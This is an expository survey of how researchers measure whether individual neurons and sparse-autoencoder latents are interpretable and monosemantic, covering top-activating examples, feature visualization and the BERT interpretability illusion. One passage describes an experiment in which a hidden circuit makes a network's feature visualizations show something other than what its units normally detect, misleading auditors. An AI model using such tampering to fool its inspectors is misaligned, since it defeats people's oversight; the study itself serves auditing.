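# Measuring how interpretable and monosemantic individual network units are

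## Units, activations and what "monosemantic" means

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing one layer of numbers after another. Training sets the weights that connect the layers, and no engineer assigns meanings to the numbers in between. Some of these numbers still track something recognisable. One may be high whenever a picture contains a dog and near zero otherwise. Others are high for both dogs and cars, or track nothing that anyone can put into words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have devised measures of how closely an individual number tracks one recognisable thing. They use the scores to find numbers worth studying and, more importantly, to argue that one way of dividing up a network's activity is easier to understand than another.

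### Units, activations and probe datasets

A *unit* is one coordinate of a network's internal activity, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. The most familiar unit is the neuron. For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many image models, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define the neurons of a layer as the coordinates of the vector

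*m* = φ(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of numbers arriving from earlier in the network, *W* and *b* hold trained weights, and φ is a fixed function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With a ReLU, "the unit fires" has a plain meaning: its activation is above zero. Other functions let small negative values through, and then somebody has to pick a threshold.

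A unit usually has many activations for a single input. A language model computes one for every *token*, a word or fragment of a word processed as one item. An image network computes one for every region of the picture. In a convolutional network, the grid of values that one filter produces across the image is called a *channel*, and it also counts as a unit. To get one number per image, researchers commonly average over the regions, as Dravid and colleagues did. This discards information, because an activation of 8.0 in only one of sixteen regions and an activation of 0.5 in all sixteen both average to 0.5.

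Researchers can't check a unit on every possible input, so they record its activations on a finite set of inputs called the *probe dataset*, which need not be the network's training data. Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for their image models and about 10 million tokens of text to compare neurons across language models.

### One concept or several

A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It also describes one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

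These cases are easy because nobody would group the triggers together. The definition is less firm than these cases suggest, because it depends on what counts as a "concept" and what counts as "unrelated". In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), a concept is a property of the input that most humans would recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues require only a distinct, reusable piece of information that can recur across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A unit that reliably tracks a texture with no name could be monosemantic under the 2026 definition but not the 2024 one. Barez and colleagues also count a neuron as polysemantic only if intervening on its activations affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. The definition in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) has no such causal condition and requires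 only that activation reliably match a specific semantic pattern.

"Unrelated" is even harder to define. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes *faceted* neurons, which fire for several things with a shared meaning (knives, forks and spoons), from polysemantic neurons, which fire for things without one (dice and poetry), but acknowledges that "shared meaning" is a subjective test. The answer can also depend on the level of detail. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concepts are groups like "mammal" and polysemantic if they are species. A claim that a unit is monosemantic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

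### Sparse autoencoder latents

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has dimensions, so that several properties must share each neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that properties can also share neurons when the network has enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that a dog in the picture produces the activations (0.7, 0.7) and a car produces (0.7, −0.7). The two directions are at right angles, so the neurons together distinguish dogs from cars perfectly, but the first neuron alone responds identically to both. Using axes that point along the dog and car directions would give each property its own coordinate.

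A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding better axes. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the activation vector *x* of the original network goes through an encoder, which computes

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)ᵢ

and a decoder then rebuilds the vector as

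*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

*W*ₑ, *b*, *c* and the directions *d*ᵢ are all learned. Training lowers the squared error between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*ᵢ, and the penalty drives most of the *f*ᵢ to zero on any one input. Each *f*ᵢ is the activation of one *latent*. Like any other unit, a latent has one number per token or image region, so the same measures apply to it. Many papers call latents "features", but *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses that word for any interpretable property encoded in neurons. Keeping the two uses separate matters because the measures are meant to test whether a latent encodes such a property.

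Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096. Because the training uses only activations, a latent could in principle describe a regularity in the data that the original network never uses. They raise this possibility and test it separately.

### What rests on the measurement

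Bricken and colleagues chiefly claimed that latents are significantly more monosemantic than neurons. As part of their evidence, one author scored 412 slices of the activation range, taken from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which units were which. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and how well the activations and output effects agreed with it. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median slice of a latent scored 12, and scores above 8 seemed, "very subjectively", quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it is based on one author's ratings.

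*DUNE* (2026) presents a method for disentangling polysemantic neurons and reports that it produces substantially more monosemantic neurons than competing methods, according to several monosemanticity metrics. Such rankings are only as reliable as the metrics behind them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Korznikov and co-workers, who kept sparse autoencoders (SAEs) close to their random starting directions during training and found that these scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training discovered the network's own concepts.

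### Five properties that come apart

Part of the difficulty is that papers slide between properties that have no necessary connection:

- *Interpretable*: a person can say when the unit fires.
- *Monosemantic*: the unit responds to one concept.
- *Selective*: the unit's activation is higher, on average, for one class of inputs than for the others.
- *Sparse*: the unit fires on few inputs.
- *Important*: the network's output depends on the unit.

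A unit can be interpretable without being monosemantic. Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires on every picture of a bicycle or a waterfall and on nothing else. That description predicts the unit perfectly, so the unit is interpretable, but it responds to two unrelated concepts, so it is not monosemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that most automatic scoring confuses these two properties. In such scoring, one language model writes a description of a unit and another tries to predict activations from it. If the description can be any length, a unit with five unrelated triggers can score as high as a unit with one, because the description can list all five. They conclude that such scores alone cannot support a claim of monosemanticity. The objection seems right for unlimited descriptions. Limiting their length, as Zhang and Wang do, weakens the objection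 but does not settle how many concepts a short phrase may cover.

A unit that fires wherever there is grass responds to one concept, but its average activation may be equally high for the classes "cow", "horse" and "football pitch", so it is monosemantic without being selective for any of them. A unit for daylight could fire on 6,000 images out of 10,000 and be monosemantic without being sparse. A unit that fired on only ten of those images, five of violins and five of snowploughs, would be sparse but not monosemantic.

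That last case has a counterpart in trained networks. Bricken and colleagues tried to get monosemantic neurons by forcing sparsity, even allowing only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In the example they use to explain why, a network has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain in that quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training rewards lower loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing here is in superposition.

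Importance differs most from the other properties because a unit's activations do not determine it. A unit that fires on all dogs and only on dogs is interpretable, monosemantic, selective and sparse, but if its outgoing weights are all zero, deleting it would not change the network's output. Another unit might follow no pattern that anyone can describe and still affect every prediction the network makes. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) therefore computes importance and monosemanticity from different quantities. For an ordinary neuron in the small networks studied there, importance is the size of the neuron's weight in the final output multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. Monosemanticity is the fraction of the neuron's total activation energy that comes from the one cluster of inputs in which it specialises.

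Zhang and Wang found signs that an SAE's more important latents can be less interpretable. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest average share of total activation were systematically less interpretable than the others. Share of activation is only a proxy for importance, since a strongly active latent may have little effect on later computation. But if the pattern holds, averaging over all latents, most of which are minor, makes an SAE look more interpretable than its most important latents are.

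### Three choices behind every measure

Anyone scoring a unit has to decide which inputs to look at, where the concept comes from, and how to compare the unit with it. Dravid and colleagues similarly write that judgements of monosemanticity depend on the input distribution, the evaluation procedure and the level of semantic detail. Zhang and Wang add that these judgements depend on which models write and grade the explanations.

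The choice of inputs includes both the probe dataset and which of its examples are used to judge the unit. A unit that responds to both dogs and cars will look like a dog unit if the dataset contains only pet photographs. Within a dataset, Dravid and colleagues judged each image unit by the 20 images with the highest average activation, whereas Bricken and colleagues drew examples from eleven evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation.

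Concepts can come from labels that people attached to the data beforehand, or from a description that a person or a language model writes after seeing what activates the unit. In an artificial task, the researcher may know the true concepts because they generated the data. For such a task, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) presents each true feature alone, at unit strength, and divides the neuron's largest response by the sum of δ, a constant, and its positive responses to all the features. Ignoring δ, a neuron that gives 3 for one feature, 1 for another and nothing for the rest scores 3/4, and a neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary. This ratio can't be calculated for a large trained network, because nobody knows the network's true features.

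A unit can also be scored without naming a concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) scores a latent by how much the images that activate it resemble one another, meaning how much they activate the same other latents. The reasoning is that images that activate a "bird wings" latent will tend to share beaks and feathers too. The score measures whether a unit's inputs belong together rather than what the unit means, and it depends on how one measures resemblance.

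The comparison can produce a yes-or-no verdict, a correlation or an overlap. With a labelled concept, one can count how often the concept is present when the unit fires (*specificity*) or how often the unit fires when the concept is present (*sensitivity*), and a unit may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Different comparisons can give conflicting results for the same unit. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) scored 50 latents by the similarity of the items that activated them, with results between about 0.075 and 0.201. It cautions that a latent can receive a consistent, sensible label from a language model and still score low, because the items under that label lie far apart in the space used to compute similarity.

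### The dog-and-car unit

A small invented example lets us compare the measures on the same numbers. The probe dataset has 10,000 images in 20 classes of 500, including dogs and cars, and every image belongs to exactly one class. The *dog-and-car unit* has one activation per image and fires on 200 images.

| Class | Number of images | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 120 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 380 | 0 |
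| Car | 60 | 1.0 |
| Car | 440 | 0 |
| The other 18 classes | 20 | 0.5 |
| The other 18 classes | 8,980 | 0 |

The 20 weak activations are scattered over the other classes and have no theme. The images are labeled only by class, so the table cannot show whether the 120 dogs differ from the remaining 380 in some way the labels miss, such as breed or pose. The table also omits the unit's outgoing weights, so it cannot show whether the network's output depends on the unit.

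## Reading a unit from the inputs that activate it most

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers often try this first because it needs no labelled data and works on any kind of unit. But similar top inputs are weaker evidence than they seem that a unit stands for a single concept, because that conclusion relies on assumptions that their similarity can't confirm.

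### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Run every input in the probe dataset through the network and record the unit's activation on each.
2. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the top *k*, often somewhere between 9 and 100.
3. Mark the part of each input that is responsible for the activation.
4. Look for a theme that the marked parts share, and put it into words.

Marking the part of an input that activates a unit is easy for text, because every token has its own activation. It is harder for images, because a unit in a late layer can receive input from much of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back to the pixels. To trace one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and passed it through the network's operations in reverse, which produced a rough image of the structure that had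 caused it. For each channel, they showed these images for the nine strongest activations beside the original image patches.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, hid small patches of an image to find which part of it activated a unit. They took the unit's top images from a set of about 200,000 and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a patch hidden in a different place in every copy. A part of the image mattered if hiding it changed the activation a lot. For units in the last convolutional stage, the region that mattered averaged about 72 pixels across over the top images, although the architecture allowed these units to respond to a region 195 pixels across.

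Crowd workers also named the units systematically. Each worker saw a unit's top 60 images, cropped to the regions responsible for the activation, described their common theme in their own words, and marked the images that did not fit it. A unit's precision was the share of images that did fit, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Many units in the later layers responded to objects, even though one of the two networks was trained only on scene labels. The precision figures cover only the top 60 images, though, and the worker who judged the fit had chosen the theme from those same images.

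Public websites now apply the procedure on a large scale. In 2020 OpenAI's *Microscope* published visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. Neuronpedia, a site for inspecting language models, lets users search over 50 million latents and other directions. Each has a page showing its top-activating texts and how often it fires. Language models write many of the site's labels. For one type of label, Neuronpedia gives the labeling model the top-activating tokens, with 24 tokens of text around each maximum.

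The probe datasets behind these pages differ, so the top examples on two pages may come from very different kinds of text. For a latent from a small Google model, Neuronpedia used 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens from a general text collection, or about 4.7 million tokens. For a latent from a 27-billion-parameter Google model, it used about 122 million tokens of chat conversations.

### Synthesised inputs

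Instead of searching a dataset for strongly activating inputs, one can compute such an input. This is *feature visualization*. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it, the process starts from an image *x* of random noise and uses derivatives to adjust the pixels step by step. In its simplest form, each step is

*x* ← *x* + η ∇ₓ *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the unit's activation and η a small step size. In practice researchers add constraints that keep the image from dissolving into fine-grained noise. The attraction is that a synthetic image need not contain the background clutter of a photograph, so whatever appears in it should be what raises the activation.

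The synthetic images sometimes reveal a second trigger, as with a neuron that reacts to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. But in the last layer covered by the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, they become "mostly nonsensical collages", and the reader usually needs natural examples as well. A later section describes experiments that compared how much synthetic and natural images help people.

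Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can be unrelated to what a unit normally does. They added a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1. The circuit included a detector that was 99.49% accurate at distinguishing natural photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. When the input was a photograph, the circuit passed on the activation of, say, a feather unit. When the input was synthetic, it passed on the activation of a doughnut unit. The resulting unit responded to feathers in ordinary use, but its visualization showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of a second network nearly identical without reducing its accuracy.

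This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it mainly concerns auditors who inspect models that others have trained. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. For units in the last layer, where each unit's class is known, they compared the activations that a visualization produced in earlier layers with those from photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, activations from a "cat" visualization resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using the method to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it.

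Suppose someone knows the inputs at which a unit reaches its maximum and minimum, and the activations there, and wants to predict its activation on any other input. If they always guess the midpoint of the two activations, they are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because there is always a network function with the same two extremes on which the rule does at least that badly. This is a worst-case result, and units in trained networks may be more predictable. But the underlying point also applies to natural examples. The ten highest activations in a dataset of 10,000 images show only that the other 9,990 are no higher.

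### From ten pictures to a concept

Anyone who goes from ten pictures of dogs to "this unit detects dogs" relies on four premises:

- The top inputs share a theme.
- The theme itself drives the unit, and not something that accompanies it.
- The theme also accounts for the unit's lower activations.
- All of this holds on other data.

The procedure directly tests only whether the top inputs share a theme, and often they do not. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, roughly 40% of units failed to reach 75% precision even on their top 60 images. The dog-and-car unit passes easily because its 120 highest activations are all 2.0 and all come from dogs. Any top 10 or top 60 therefore shows only dogs, and the first car appears at position 121.

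A theme that people notice in a unit's top inputs may not be what activates it. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel whose top patches seemed to have little in common, but projecting its activity back to the pixels showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects. If the objects had all been horses, a viewer would probably have called it a horse unit. Covering parts of an image guards against this mistake. In several images, they confirmed that a channel's activity dropped sharply when a grey square hid the region they had identified.

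Even the right region has many properties, though. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two descriptions, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", from the same images that most activated one neuron. They then generated new pictures of each. The neuron responded strongly to 98% of the pictures of curly coats but to only 26% of those of beards.

The label "dog detector" fails for the dog-and-car unit at lower activations. Of the 200 images that activate the unit, 60 show cars and 20 show other things. Of the 500 dog images, 380 don't activate it at all. A milder version of this second problem occurs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit that looks like a monarch butterfly detector because monarchs so consistently produce its strongest activations. But its activations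 on monarch images range from 0 to 95, with a mean of about 39, and are exactly zero for 72 of those images (5.8%). The paper calls the detector label misleading. That seems fair if "detector" means that the unit reliably separates monarchs from everything else, though most monarchs activate it. Only examples from lower in the activation range can reveal such problems, and a later section explains how researchers sample them.

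The theme must also hold across datasets. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used scene photographs to identify an airplane unit in a network trained on scenes, then verified the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, which has different images and classes. In the language model BERT, however, the top sentences for the same unit had different themes in different datasets, as the next section describes.

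### Units driven by something absent

Even when all four premises hold, top examples can leave out part of what a unit computes. A unit may respond to the absence of a concept, and the images that activate it most are then the ones in which the concept does not appear. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this causally: a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron very easily. Let *a* be the activation of an earlier unit for one concept and *b* that of an earlier unit for another. Then

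*z* = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

is highest when the first concept is present and the second is missing. Its top images will all show the first concept. They will also lack the second, but they lack thousands of other things too, and a viewer has no way to tell which absence matters.

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a channel for red and blue pixels and a negative one from a channel for green. The image patches that activated this output most showed only the red and blue pixels, so they did not reveal that green lowers its activation.

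They then looked for the same effect in standard image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer of VGG19, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. With a patch chosen from those that activated the channel least, it fell to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the corresponding values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, although the effect was smaller in that network's middle layers. Because random patches lowered the activation only slightly, damage to the picture accounts for little of the drop.

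The remedy is to look at the least-activating inputs as well as the most-activating ones, using the values before the ReLU so that negative ones still show. In the three cases that Hesse and colleagues illustrate, features of one class raised a channel's activation and features of a closely related class lowered it, as with two dog breeds, the Border Collie and the Leonberger. It is less clear how often the suppressing patterns form something a person could name. The formal definition counts any family of patterns with the same effect as a concept, so a drop in activation shows that something suppresses the channel, but not that a person could name it.

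### Scoring only the most coherent units

Top examples become even less informative when researchers use them to choose which units to evaluate. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduce a training method that they say produces monosemantic neurons without a sparsity penalty. They apply it to the outputs of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space where similar content lies close together.

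Tang and colleagues found the 20 images that activated each neuron most and used CLIP to measure how similar those images were. They kept the neurons with the highest similarity scores in each layer. For each one, a language model captioned the 20 images and wrote a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common. Two language models then judged from the captions whether the explanation applied to each image. Across 430 selected neurons and 8,600 images, the explanation applied in 82.9% of cases according to one judge and 82.4% according to the other. Tang and colleagues conclude that the neurons are highly explainable and selective.

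The evaluation can't support that conclusion for neurons in general. Tang and colleagues selected neurons whose top 20 images look alike, then scored them on whether those same 20 images share a description. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 20 would score 0.85 and the other 980 would score 0.30. The average is 0.31, but scoring only the 20 most coherent neurons would give 0.85. Tang and colleagues give no score for unselected neurons or for random directions put through the same selection, so we can't tell how much of the 0.83 comes from their training method. The two judges agreed on 91% of the images, which suggests that the individual verdicts are fairly consistent, but the selection affects both judges equally.

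The score also reflects only the strongest activations. The dog-and-car unit would probably score close to perfect, because its top 20 images are all dogs. A fairer test would include a random sample of neurons and check each explanation on images that weren't used to write it.

### Verifying a description on new images

Ji and colleagues propose a procedure that does use new images. It has three stages, which they apply to neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers:

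1. *Select.* For each neuron, divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median. Keep the neuron if the ratio is above 10, which indicates a strong response to a few images and a weak one to most, and take its top 20 images.
2. *Hypothesise.* Crop each image to its most active region, group similar crops together, and use CLIP to choose the two best-matching concepts for each group from a fixed list. A neuron with several triggers can therefore receive several descriptions.
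3. *Verify.* Have an image generator draw pictures of each concept, and count the share that activate the neuron above the threshold for the top 1% of the probe dataset. This share is the *activation rate*.

On ResNet-50 the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method in the comparison. On a network trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's pictures, the rates were 75.5% and 43.2%.

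Some of this advantage is a selection effect. The verification stage discards every description whose activation rate is below the initial average and then recomputes the average from the rest, which raises it regardless of the descriptions' quality. Without verification, the method scored 72.9% on ResNet-50, which is a better figure to compare with the 57.9%. That comparison is still not quite fair, because the first stage has already removed neurons with no clear preference. The check on individual descriptions is more convincing than the average because it can reject a plausible theme, as it did with the small round beards.

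The ratio used for selection does not work for units that are usually inactive, including most SAE latents. The dog-and-car unit has a median activation of 0, so its ratio is undefined. If the unit passed selection, its threshold would be 2.0, the level of its 100 highest activations. If generated dogs activated the unit as the dataset's dogs do, only 24% would reach that level, and the check would probably reject "dog". That rejection would be useful because it would prompt a search for what distinguishes the 120 dogs that activate the unit from the 380 that do not. "Car" would never be tested, since none of the top 20 images contains one.

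## How a unit's apparent meaning changes with the dataset

The dog-and-car unit looks like a dog detector only because the probe dataset contains many dogs, which produce all of its highest activations. Without the 500 dog pictures, the dataset has 9,500 images, and the unit fires on 80 of them. Cars produce the 60 strongest activations and the other 20 images have no common theme, so the same unit now looks like a car detector.

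A unit's top images can change from dogs to mostly cars when dogs become rarer in the dataset, even if they don't disappear completely. Suppose 5% of 10,000 images show cars, and the unit fires on 24% of dog images and 12% of car images, as before. If 12% of the images show dogs, the unit fires on 288 of them, and the top 60 images are all dogs. If only 0.5% show dogs, it fires on 12 of them, and the top 60 consist of 12 dogs and 48 cars. These dog percentages match two labelled image collections that researchers use as probe datasets. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal and 0.5% of ADE20k.

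### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final layer's vector for that token as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, and each neuron has one activation per sentence.

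They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Neuron 221 had a clear theme in three of these corpora, but a different one in each. Its top Quora questions were about what a song means. Its top passages from the question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In its top sentences from novels, characters handled small objects, for example taking a business card out of a pocket.

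To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences from a single corpus. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten sentences picked at random. A direction *v* scores a sentence with vector *x* by the dot product ⟨*v*, *x*⟩. A neuron is the special case in which *v* has a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

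| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real, since annotators agreed on one far more often for top sentences than for random ones. The patterns also covered more of the ten sentences, about 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. But random directions did as well as neurons, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything. In this setting, a shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron encodes a concept.

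Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average is hard to interpret because annotators could record several patterns for one set, so some of the 2.5 may come from a single corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues also do not report the same count for random directions or for a unit known to be monosemantic.

### Why any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, and they tested each of them to some extent.

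The corpora occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy from its vector alone. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one corpus therefore need not resemble those in another. This explains why the theme changes between corpora, but not why there is a theme at all.

They attribute the themes themselves to *local semantic coherence*: sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content. If a direction's top ten sentences lie close together, they will share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. To test this, they compared two histograms for each direction. One, *h*₁, contains the dot products between the top sentences and their ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The other, *h*₂, contains the dot products among the top sentences themselves. The *locality score* is the overlap of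 the two:

*L* = Σᵢ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σᵢ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The mean was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (*p* = 0.0004). The difference had the same sign in every corpus but was not significant at the 5% level in the two Wikipedia corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry, but the scores seem too low to support "primarily". Even for directions with a pattern, the two histograms barely overlap, so the top sentences are usually much less alike than true neighbours are. Local similarity probably contributes, but the test doesn't show how much.

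The illusion persisted without the 1% of sentences that lay furthest from the rest, and even without the furthest 10%, so a few odd sentences cannot be its only cause. Among the Quora questions, though, the furthest 1% did fill 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

The last source is the annotators, who sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. The six annotators differed widely, from just under 0.6 patterns per set to 1.6. But they didn't know which sets were random, so a tendency to see patterns should have raised all three rates. It therefore can't explain the main result, the gap between 14% and 80%.

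### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The same geometry suggests a distinction between three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more and more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has such a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
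- A *local concept* has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, and moving along any line through the space does not steadily lead to more of them.

Top examples can't distinguish these cases, because all three can produce ten similar sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal parts, and counted how often a given token occurred in each part. They called the neuron–token pair *monotone* if the count consistently rose or consistently fell across the five parts. They did this for 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus.

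In each of the four corpora, between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs were monotone, but only 1.9% were monotone in all four. Most trends found in a single corpus therefore fail in at least one of the others, as we would expect of dataset-level concepts.

The 1.9% is not comparable with the reported chance rate of 1.7%, which applies to a single corpus. Five different counts can occur in 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout, so the chance rate for one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. For four independent corpora it is (1/60)⁴, about one in 13 million. A stricter comparison multiplies the rates observed in each corpus, which gives about 0.5%. The observed 1.9% is nearly four times that, so some directions do carry over between corpora.

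The tokens with the most monotone neurons were the quotation mark (125 neurons) and "can" (120), followed by other common words such as "is", "are" and "that". The concepts that carry over between datasets are therefore mostly not the kind people look for in top examples. However, common words have less noisy counts, which makes a steady trend easier to detect, so the test may have missed global directions for rarer words.

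A neuron can thus have a real global trend that is not visible in its top ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts. Each of its top ten sentences might express a different concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### How far the result reaches

The samples were small. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals, but they can be calculated from the counts. If the sets are independent, a 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 61% to 91% for neurons, from 66% to 91% for random directions, and from 6% to 31% for random sentences. The data therefore establish a gap between top sentences and random sentences, but they don't establish that neurons are no better than random directions, because a difference of 15 percentage points either way would fit the data.

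More importantly, the 768 coordinates are components of a layer's output vector, not neurons in the sense of the first section, and no activation function acts on them one at a time. Such a function encourages a network's concepts to line up with individual coordinates during training. Without one, that pressure is largely absent, and it would be unsurprising if a coordinate were no more meaningful than any other direction. In image networks, units were more interpretable than random directions in a rotation test covered in a later section. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined only the final layer in detail and checked layers 2 and 7 informally.

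In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that some neurons behind an activation function may not be subject to the illusion. They studied *next-token neurons* in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. The outgoing weights of such a neuron point towards the vector of one token, so the neuron makes that token a more likely prediction when it fires. They found these neurons by computing the dot product between each neuron's outgoing weights and every token's vector, then keeping the neurons with the largest values.

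They give two reasons for optimism. First, a neuron that promotes the token "number" should do so in any context. Second, their prompts came from the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they counted drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and the median was four.

The first reason is stronger because one can read the token from the weights without choosing a probe dataset, although this reveals only what the neuron does to the output and not when it fires. The second is weaker because pooling several corpora can hide the illusion instead of removing it. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each BERT neuron's top ten activations in every pair of corpora. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would have shown none of the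 other corpus's theme. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text, but they did not test this directly by comparing a neuron's top prompts between the parts of the Pile.

### Image units and SAE latents

Units in image models can also get different labels on different datasets, even when the labels are assigned automatically. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection, which names a unit after the labelled concept whose regions best overlap the regions where the unit fires. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap divided by the combined area. They applied the method to one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that scored above the usual threshold of 0.04 on both, roughly half received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69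 according to the appendix). One unit was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

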